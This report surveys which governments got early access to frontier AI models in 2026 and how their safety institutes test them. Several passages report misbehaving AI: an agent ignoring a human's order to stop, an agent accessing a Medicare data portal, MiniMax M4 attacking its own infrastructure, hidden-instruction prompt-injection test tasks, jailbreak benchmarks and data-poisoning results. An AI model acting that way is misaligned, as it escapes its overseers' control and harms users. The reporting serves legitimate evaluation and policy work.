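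On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK" and reported that Britain was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation.

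In November Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The White House may have made its request before Politico learned of it. For Anthropic's most capable cyber model, the gap was at least 40 days, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

AISI has since published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off, which it almost certainly needed OpenAI's help to run. It is less clear whether Anthropic has gone back to its old practice or whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The October reversal allows companies to share their models but does not require them to.

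### Which governments got which models

The table covers five governments and the main models in these disputes. "Limited" means access mainly for defensive work. "Unknown" means there is no clear public record either way.

| Government | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Tested before release | Tested, timing unknown | Fable 5 safeguards tested before release; Mythos 5 in use by July | Tested before release | Refused before release; unknown since |
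| European Union | Sought from April; no access reported | Cyber version offered to the AI Office in May | Mythos 5: promised in June, withdrawn, given to ENISA in September | ENISA testing by 11 September | No access as of 10 September |
| Germany | Talks but no testing in April; unknown since | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Japan | Limited, from June | Limited, by June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
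| Canada | Limited, from June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Any of these governments could buy Fable 5 from 1 July, so "unknown" in that column refers only to special access. The table certainly leaves out some governments. The June expansion of Glasswing included government bodies that Anthropic did not name. Katayama also mentioned, without elaborating, an earlier disclosure about access for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so Australia and New Zealand may have had special access.

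Britain's row is clearly the strongest. It is the only one with a confirmed test before release, and it has three.

### How much access proves

The most obvious explanation is that companies give models to the governments best able to test them. In May, Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers while minimizing leaks and bureaucracy, and that AISI had a proven record whereas the AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

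This probably explains much of Britain's early lead, but it explains the rest of the year much less well. Japan and Canada had Mythos Preview three months before ENISA got any version of Mythos, and nothing public suggests that they were better at testing than the BSI. Japan's minister attributed his country's access to a promise from the US Treasury. Then in September AISI, which had more experience than any other foreign tester, was refused Mythos 5.1. Great technical skill is evidently neither necessary for a government to get a model nor enough to guarantee it.

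Access is fairly good evidence that an American company and the American government trusted a foreign body at the time. It is less reliable evidence that the body understands frontier AI, partly because that depends heavily on what the body does with the access. AISI ran a standard set of tests, compared the results with earlier models and published them. Japan had not yet started work when it announced its access. ENISA was using Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities, which may make European systems safer without the Commission learning much about where AI is heading.

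ENISA got access to its first Mythos model, Mythos 5, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag held, anyone might have been able to download a model similar to Mythos Preview at around that time. ENISA's access was still useful because Mythos 5 is a newer model, but it came very late as an early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do.

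Being refused access is also poor evidence that a government is ignorant. The BSI's talks gave it some idea of how Mythos Preview worked, and every European agency could read AISI's assessment within a week of the announcement. But they had no chance to ask their own questions, such as how the model would perform against the software that German hospitals use.

### The argument over compulsory testing

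Mythos 5.1 revived the old complaint that AISI relies on companies to volunteer their models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that such an institute "has no teeth" and argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A House of Commons committee later listed the lack of power to require such testing among the gaps in British law.

Others had made related arguments in April. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, objected that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risks of Mythos. He wanted a way for governments or other outsiders to review such models. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who advised the Commission on its code of practice, called for agreed disclosure rules and oversight.

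Anthropic also says it wants binding rules. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (June 2026), it said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" legal process. But it was arguing with the US government about the export order, so this is weak support for giving the UK or the EU a right to inspect its models.

The British government defends the voluntary system. Asked about Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with industry, including Anthropic, and cited the recent tests of GPT-6 Astra. The government could also have compared Britain with the EU, which had a far stronger law all year. No EU body is known to have received Mythos Preview, but AISI tested it before Anthropic announced it.

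That comparison slightly favors the voluntary system, because Mythos Preview was not on the European market and the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect when it asked for the model. A fairer test would involve a model that a company sells in Europe but declines to show to officials.

Some also fear that companies will give governments less access if pressed too hard. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech for the Mythos 5.1 decision and suggested that a country that censored less might get earlier access. No public evidence supports his explanation. The White House gave a different reason for its own request, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had just received Mythos 5 even though the EU regulates more eagerly than Britain.

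The American government caused much of the trouble with access in 2026, which is the harder problem for supporters of compulsory testing. It blocked foreign access in June and asked for the delay in September. It may also have caused the refusal of access to Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access. A British statute can't overrule an American export order. If the two conflicted, a company would almost certainly obey the American order and, if necessary, stop selling in Britain.

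Parliament could still make a difference by requiring tests before a company sells a model to the British public, and by applying the requirement to the underlying model with its safeguards off. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, Anthropic could not then have sold Fable 5.1 in Britain while withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Companies would also have a commercial reason to lobby the White House for Britain's access. However, British customers might get some models late or not at all, and the law would not give AISI access to a model that is never sold in Britain.

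Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy institute, thinks the arrangement is unlikely to last. McBride called it "unserious" for a British AI strategy to rely on AISI beyond the next two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal is some evidence against this view, but one change of mind by this administration is a weak basis for a strategy.

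Withholding models from foreign testers can also hurt the American government. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If AISI doesn't see a model before release, nobody with its experience can catch what the American testers missed before the model is out. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had warned in July that restricting access for allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis.

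Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of companies that test AI, and to research problems such as how to trace what an AI agent has done. They think it could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. Both plans would give AISI useful work during the next interruption, but wouldn't enable it to tell a minister what an unreleased model can do.

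## China, where the developers are at home

Chinese officials who want to understand a near-frontier model can start with companies in their own country. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong systems for coding, reasoning and agentic tasks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, in June 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai (also called Zhipu), alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. In AISI's cyber tests, the same model was four to seven months behind the best closed models.

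The people who trained GLM-5.2 work under Chinese law, so a ministry can call them in and question them about unfinished work. The EU can send Anthropic written questions and Britain can request its voluntary cooperation, but neither can summon its developers for questioning. China's access is useful only if officials ask the right questions, and Chinese regulators seem to have asked mostly about censorship.

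### How officials learn about models

The most formal channel is registration. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must put its model through a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* calls this filing the primary clearance for such services. The CAC works on it with technical bodies such as CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team.

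The CAC has a short route for passing what it learns to China's top leaders. It sits under a Communist Party commission on cyberspace whose senior figures include Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. Asia Society therefore expects warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly, though this is an inference from the organisation chart and no documented case supports it.

It is less clear whether the filing produces warnings worth sending. The CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which suggests that controlling information is a priority for the agency. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of four analysts' notes on July's World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, Alvin Graylin reports that contacts close to the regulators told him "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, also from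 July, adds that the government did not seem to check new models for cyber or biological capabilities. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has described the rules for frontier AI as relying mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, with no requirement for regular red teaming.

The filing gives officials a list of models, a contact at each company and a good idea of how each model handles politically sensitive topics. They probably learn little from it about whether a model can hack into a bank. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) is right that the CAC could use its existing powers to stop a dangerous model, but the CAC would first have to know that the model was dangerous.

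State laboratories are better placed than outside testers to understand large models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the government supports, trains its own, including the InternLM family, so its staff know about things outside testers rarely see, such as the versions of a model saved at different stages of training. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group of the national cybersecurity standards committee, whose vice-chairs include CNCERT and police and security evaluators. Through this group, what the laboratory learns can reach both the people who write technical standards and the security services.

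But Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it might judge. AISI has no legal right of access either, but it doesn't sell a rival product.

Companies and ministries also talk to each other. The Commerce Ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting exports of advanced models, according to the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026). ChinaTalk reports that developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators, and that a company with an exceptional model would probably mention it before release, because surprising the government could bring a crackdown. The state also owns part of DeepSeek, and as an owner it can ask questions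 that a regulator may not think of.

These conversations matter more in China because the companies publish so little. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run private tests and shown officials the results. If they did not, officials also lack safety results for most of these models, and having the developers in the same country won't solve that.

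The armed forces have their own channel, the "rapid response groups" under the Central Military Commission. Since 2018, these groups have looked for commercial breakthroughs in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an and passed them to military users. Asia Society thinks the groups were still working in 2026, despite purges in the army.

Finally, Chinese officials can read foreign research, much of it free. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. China Daily covered it, including the finding that Chinese open-weight models were in some cases less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Within weeks, Liu and Yuan (2026) summarised it for Fudan University in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. AISI's published results are just as easy to get, so a Chinese analyst who reads English can follow British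 testing almost as closely as a French one can. European officials mostly depend on a few newsletters for translations of Chinese work.

### The safety institutes

China has no single counterpart to AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI summit, is a network of existing institutions, though some foreigners took it for such a counterpart. It doesn't test models itself, but several of its members do. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits it to prominent thinkers, and its backers include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. It has mainly produced meetings, including a safety session at the 2025 World AI Conference, so it gives foreigners a point of contact but adds little to what the Chinese government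 knows about any model.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded the same month, is led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It publishes tests as well as research on how to classify risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory works with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that links safety researchers in China and abroad. In July 2025 they published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers how a developer should identify risks, set thresholds and respond when a model crosses one. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. Concordia also runs its own monitoring platform, and in August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*).

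The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), part of the industry ministry's system, is closest to the ministries. It has run a safety benchmark since April 2024, with help from an industry alliance that involves the companies.

| Body | Evaluation | Models tested | Closed American models included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | None of its own | – | – |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Risk report, version 1.5 (February 2026) | 13 | Yes, four |
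| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | ForesightSafety Bench (February 2026) | 22 | Yes, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| CAICT | Safety tests (July 2025) | 15 | No |

### What their tests found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, alongside eight Chinese models and an open model from Google. The report covers five dangers: cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, AI research that escapes control, and models copying themselves. The first edition, in 2025, also covered biological and chemical weapons and collusion between models, but the new one does not update that work.

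The cyber tests resemble AISI's. The team gave models capture-the-flag puzzles from a public collection, to solve on an isolated computer with standard hacking tools. It then had them attack 32 simulated environments, 17 of them new and more complex. On the puzzles, models solved easy and medium problems but consistently failed those that needed long planning or the hardest kinds of reverse engineering. They also tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at working out why something had failed.

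That was a reasonable description of the models on sale in January 2026, when testing ended. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. An official in Beijing who relied on the Shanghai report would have had badly outdated information within two months. British testers had the unreleased model, while Chinese testers had to work with what was already on the market, so the lag reflected access much more than the laboratory's skill.

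Some of the other experiments depend less on having the newest model. The team found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its training data was flawed. It also found that newer reasoning models were much better at changing other models' opinions, and that extra training could reduce those shifts by up to 62%. These results are useful to any government, and AISI or others could try to repeat them.

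The Beijing institute's *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides safety into 94 narrow topics, from privacy to self-replication. It tested 22 models, first with direct requests and then with five kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude models scored as the safest, with the DeepSeek and GPT families level with them or just behind. Meta's Llama models looked safe under direct requests, but their failure rate rose severalfold or more under jailbreaks.

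Nearly all the models did well on familiar subjects such as hate speech and crime. They did much worse when they worked as agents or answered scientific questions, and some agents fixated on a goal and ignored a human's instruction to stop. The institute also found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version.

A Chinese institute that ranks an American company first is probably not skewing its results to please Beijing. But much of the benchmark tests whether models refuse dangerous requests rather than whether they could fulfil them. A model that could help make a pathogen but refuses can score as well as one that lacks the necessary biology knowledge. The benchmark would therefore be a poor guide to what someone could do with a stolen model or one stripped of its safeguards.

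CAICT tests products that Chinese companies sell. In July 2025 it graded 15 models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek), apparently for coding safety. It rated one "controllable", three low risk, nine medium and two high. In a separate test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. The concern there was mostly about content, which fits Graylin's account of what regulators care about.

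ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most of its results, though the ministry can presumably learn the names. In 2026 CAICT again invited companies to register and offered certificates to those that took part, so a company that suspects its model is dangerous can choose not to register. The 2025 round included no American models, so officials could not use it to see how far the domestic ones were from the frontier.

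The industry ministry appears to want something broader. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had begun to build a state-led benchmark for large models. Chen mentioned concerns about data leaks and hallucinations, so the benchmark may not help much with cyberattacks or biology.

The larger weakness is what Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models but can't stop a release, while the CAC can stop a release but is much less skilled at testing. The United States and Britain have the same gap. Britain's AISI can't block a model, but British ministers at least know which body to ask.

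### What the leaders have heard and said

The Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, sometimes invites an expert to lecture it in a "collective study session". Gao Wen, a computer scientist, gave the 2018 lecture on AI and later became one of the first influential Chinese scientists to write about catastrophic risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it was at first unclear whether such worries reached policymakers. Leaders had talked for years about "controllable" AI, but they seemed to mean that China, rather than foreigners, should control it.

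The Politburo chose Zheng Nanning, a computer vision expert who rarely spoke about large models, to speak at its April 2025 session. He was an odd choice if the leaders wanted to hear about frontier AI. However, the official account of the session called for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes this as among the most specific safety language in any high-level document up to then. State media mentioned "loss of control" of AI after another leadership session in early 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #25*.

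The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, covers both industry and risk. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the plan includes model evaluation, management of AI risks throughout a system's life, and government purchases of computing power. The mention of evaluation gives ministries a reason to fund it, but the plan doesn't specify how good the evaluation must be or whether senior officials will read the results.

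Emergency planning has covered frontier risks less thoroughly. In September 2025 the national standards committee issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found only a brief reference to frontier risks in them. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the committee and CNCERT published the same month, covers these risks better, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework isn't binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats it as good evidence of how the party-state tries to understand a technology before deciding what to do. Version 3.0 followed a year later.

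Officials have been quicker to notice security problems in a system that people were already using. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread fast in China in early 2026. The industry ministry warned about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February, and in mid-March CNCERT described how hidden instructions could hijack it. The standards committee then produced a 90-page report on the risks of agents.

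The official reaction to Mythos was slower and vaguer. On 7 May, a month after Anthropic announced the model, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about possible AI talks with the United States. The ministry said it had "no information available at this time", as Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* recounts. Later that month, after Xi's summit with Trump, Beijing announced a new AI dialogue. In June Zhou Haibing, a vice minister of the state planning agency, spoke of strengthening prevention and exploring cooperation on AI oversight.

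In July Xi gave his first speech at WAIC. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that China must "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control". The Politburo had called for the same three mechanisms, in the same order, 15 months earlier, when no model like Mythos existed. Mythos therefore can't have given Chinese officials the idea, though it may have persuaded Xi to say it in person, in front of foreigners.

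### Does Beijing see more than an industrial tool?

Triolo thinks that China's government does understand frontier AI. He calls Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and sees a network of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies that is becoming a serious counterpart to Western testers. Kristy Loke, who contributed to the same collection, notes that Xi divided the risks into those internal and external to AI systems, which is roughly the Western distinction between loss of control and misuse. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory had already argued, in a commentary on the CAC's website, that the aim of policy had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The CAC's decision to publish the commentary suggests that it did not object to this view.

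Graylin, who attended the same conference, came away with a different impression. He found that Chinese developers treated safety as a matter of compliance, paid little attention to biological or nuclear misuse, and mostly did not treat loss of control as a priority. They described AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and as one of several long-term goals. The companies need the support of local officials, who have to deliver jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability. The Cairo Review similarly describes China's AI sector as an ecosystem designed through industrial policy for economic growth.

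Others doubt that the scientists who worry most have much influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged in 2025 that academic debates about AI had limited effect on policy. One of ChinaTalk's writers suspects that Xi's WAIC speech was aimed mainly at a foreign audience, and compares it with his defence of free trade at Davos in 2017, after which China put economic pressure on its neighbours.

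Graylin's evidence about developers and regulators is good, but the definition of AGI is a weak part of it. An AI that can do human work is close to what many American companies mean by the term. A government that expected such an AI would have good reason to prepare for lost jobs, a stronger military and cheaper cyberattacks. It could see AI as an industrial tool and still have a fairly accurate idea of how much is at stake. It would probably miss the possibility that AI could stop following instructions or begin to speed up its own development.

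Some signs point to an official position between the two. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A year later the World Internet Conference similarly ranked misuse, false information and attacks on critical systems above catastrophic risks, whose triggers it called "insufficiently understood". This ranking is defensible, and it is what one would expect from officials who have read the arguments and don't find them urgent.

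This may have changed since Graylin's visit. Concordia AI reports that in September 2026 the CAC itself drew attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology. Concordia wants Chinese officials to care about these issues and may be quick to notice when they do, but the regulator probably would not have raised them if it still thought only about content. Most likely, China's leaders have known the outline of the problem since about 2025, while the agencies that handle models every day have only recently begun to look for it.

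### What outsiders and Beijing cannot see

Nobody outside the system can read the advice that Xi gets. ChinaTalk's writers follow Chinese AI for a living and had the same speeches to work from, but their guesses at the chance that Beijing would keep its own Mythos-level model secret ranged from 10% to 45%. One of them also worries that everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the leadership has a stake in the AI race. Britain has a milder version of this problem because AISI recruits from the companies it tests, but AISI's published results let outsiders check some of what ministers hear.

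Public statements are an unreliable substitute because they also serve diplomatic and commercial interests. At Davos in 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called AI competition a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He may well have believed it, but China also had an interest in saying so while it objected to American limits on chip exports. Calls for openness and global cooperation also help its companies find customers abroad. The companies are not always better informed than foreigners about the government's plans. In July their leaders said they felt no pressure to stop releasing open models, just as Reuters was reporting that officials might restrict them. By late October China had introduced new export controls on AI, though Concordia did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

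The Chinese government's own knowledge of frontier AI is also incomplete. No Chinese institution is known to have received Mythos Preview. According to the Cairo Review, it is politically impossible for the US to share even a defensive version of such a model with China. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't assess the safety of systems they can't use, but to US officials this sounds like a request for technology.

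Chinese developers have sometimes found other ways to gain access to American models. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. If so, their engineers must have learned a great deal about what Claude could do, though only in the version Anthropic sold to the public. They would have had good reason not to tell officials, who might keep a record of it.

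China's access to powerful models now depends less on American companies. In June, Z.ai cofounder Jie Tang predicted that China would have a model to match Mythos before the end of the year. In December, MiniMax unveiled M4. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the model broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known weakness, found many serious flaws in widely used software and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure during testing. Days before M4 was unveiled, DeepSeek had published a policy on systemic risk, with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted twelve companies worldwide with policies of this kind a year earlier.

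MiniMax left some of M4's abilities out of the public version and will offer them only to a few approved research institutions in China. The Global Times, a state newspaper, reported this but did not name the institutions. Shanghai AI Laboratory would be an obvious candidate. AISI tested Mythos Preview before anyone in Beijing could, but it would have to ask MiniMax for access to M4's withheld abilities.

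## Testing institutes in Asia, Canada and Australia

Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India have all set up AI safety institutes. None of these countries has developers as close to the frontier as China's, and none has Britain's record of testing American models before release. The best public evidence of what these institutes can do comes from tests that several of them ran together.

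| Country | Where the institute sits | Start | Published funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with the government agency IMDA | May 2024 | S$50m for the whole centre, from October 2022 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Unclear |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | Unclear |
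| Canada | Innovation ministry | November 2024 | C$50m over five years at launch |
| Australia | Industry department | Announced November 2025, operating June 2026 | A$29.8m over four years |
| India | A government hub that works through universities | Announced January 2025 | Unclear |

Singapore turned an existing research centre into its institute. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, the centre does the technical work with IMDA, which also develops policy and deals with foreign partners. Testers therefore work closely with the people who write the rules. The page gives no staff number, and the S$50m grant is a poor guide to spending on frontier AI because it began before the institute did and also covers work such as data sharing.

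Japan's institute published guides to evaluation and red teaming in 2024, and has since worked with Singapore on translating safety benchmarks. Canada's institute has worked with Singapore to study whether language models grade answers consistently across languages. It also led a research agenda on AI-generated content with Australia, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. This work is useful, but most of it concerns how to test models, so ministers may not learn from it what the newest models can do.

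India is the hardest of the six to assess. It isn't a member of the International Network, although the members planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras was a partner in a regional testing event that Singapore organised, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), but one university's participation is very weak evidence of how well the government understands frontier AI.

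### Australia's institute

The founding of Australia's institute is unusually well documented because the government released internal briefs under its freedom of information law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) includes submissions to ministers from November 2025 and February 2026. They describe four teams: one tracks emerging risks, one tests advanced models, one advises agencies and deals with the intelligence services, and one handles requests from regulators. The institute has no legal powers over companies.

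The Australian institute's budget is about A$7.5m a year. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, contrasts this with around A$460m for Britain, though the two sums may cover different periods. The centre also reports that the institute's head, the philosopher Kate Conroy, plans to work on immediate harms to Australians as well as frontier risks, which is a lot to cover on this budget.

Hiring may be a bigger problem than money. Under the November brief, the institute must follow the Australian public service's ordinary recruitment procedures, whereas Britain exempted AISI from similar rules so that it could compete with AI companies for staff. The department expected to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. The institute began operating on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

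Australia's AI Safety Institute had some technical specialists of its own by then. The *About us* page on its website also lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency, as technical partners. Both are much older than the institute, so counting only its own staff would understate the expertise the government can draw on.

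The website also mentions agreements with frontier developers. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that under one of them, Anthropic will share its findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* provides for "technical exchanges" with the Australian institute. Anthropic has similar arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes.

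Arrangements to exchange findings or run joint evaluations don't guarantee early access, since a company can do both after it has released a model. Britain had a similar arrangement and far more experience, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to AISI first.

Australia may learn more from its agreement with Britain. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and UK strengthen partnership* describes plans to share information on emerging capabilities and do joint research. Britain's AISI has seen many models that Australia's testers have not, though its arrangements with developers may limit what it can share.

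In November 2026 the Australian government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A regulator could have the legal powers that the institute lacks, but it would also need staff who understand the answers it gets, as the EU AI Office has found.

### The agentic exercise of July 2025

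The International Network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its first joint test, that autumn, used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, in which members checked how well models followed safety rules in different languages. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) notes that Australia relied partly on CSIRO researchers for the second test.

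The Network's third exercise, whose results it published in July 2025, was the largest up to then. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account. Every member except the United States took part, although the testers used some American software. They studied agents, with Singapore leading the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading those on cyber attacks.

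Participation alone is weak evidence of skill, because the jobs varied so much in difficulty.

| Country | Fraud and leaks | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the work, ran the main tests, contributed Hindi | – |
| Japan | Checked the English scoring | – |
| South Korea | Checked the English scoring, ran extra tests on model size and settings | Helped analyse results |
| Canada | Contributed Farsi | Helped analyse results |
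| Australia | Checked the English scoring, proposed new measures | Ran tests, with Britain and the EU AI Office |
| India | Did not take part | Did not take part |

Australia ran these cyber tests four months before its government announced an institute. An institute's founding date is therefore a poor guide to when a country's officials first had access to people with the relevant skills.

#### Fraud and leaks

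The team took most of its tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Members then translated the 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools, such as email and banking functions, from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran two models as agents on Moonshot, its free testing software. Two other models graded the results, followed by human annotators.

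There were three kinds of task:

- **Malicious request:** the user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent should refuse.
- **Hidden instruction:** the user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page tells the agent to steal data or send money to a stranger.
- **Careless request:** the user asks the agent to post some tweets from a file, for example, and one of them contains a password.

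Seah and colleagues do not name the models. Model A, a large closed model, behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average across the nine languages, and Model B, a smaller open-weight model, did so in about 23%. The best results for a single model and type of risk were 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the previous exercise, which tested only conversation. The models and tasks differed between the two exercises, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but agents did look considerably harder to make safe.

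The models did slightly better in English than in the other languages overall, but only because of Model A. The team found no consistent pattern across languages. In Telugu, one model replied in the right language only about half the time.

The grading models were not reliable enough to replace people. One model's grades differed from the human annotators' grades in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's differed in 23% to 41%. The models were usually too lenient. Their grades differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an institute that automated all its grading would get its least reliable results in some of the languages where it had the most to contribute.

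South Korea's extra tests covered six open-weight models. Larger models usually behaved more safely than smaller ones in the same family, but one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller counterpart. The Korean team could not tell whether that model was less safe or the automatic grader had made mistakes.

#### Cyber attacks

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office used two other open-weight models, E and F, and two public collections of hacking puzzles. They gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle, then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results.

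The choice of puzzles affected success rates most. Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts in the easier collection and Model F in about 57%, but both succeeded in only about 10% in the harder one. Rewording the instructions and removing a single tool had no significant effect on overall success. When testers removed one programming tool, the agents often ran the same commands through another.

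The models also failed in different ways. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs. Model E kept going, but in over half of its attempts at the easier puzzles it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Raising its token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million therefore barely helped.

Seah and colleagues rightly warn that this last result may not apply to more capable models, and it could mislead officials about those models. Nine months later, Mythos Preview was still making progress in one of AISI's tests at 100 million tokens.

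### Problems in comparing the results

The scoring mixed up safety and competence. An agent that failed a harmless task because it could not work a tool got the same "fail" as an agent that leaked a password. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, so the pass rates make the models look less safe than they were.

In other tasks, models looked safer because they were less competent. Canada's testers found that Model B did eight percentage points better in Farsi than in English on sensitive information. After looking more closely, they concluded that the model was worse at following the malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. This is a good example of what an expert reader adds, because the raw score alone suggested that the model was safer in Farsi.

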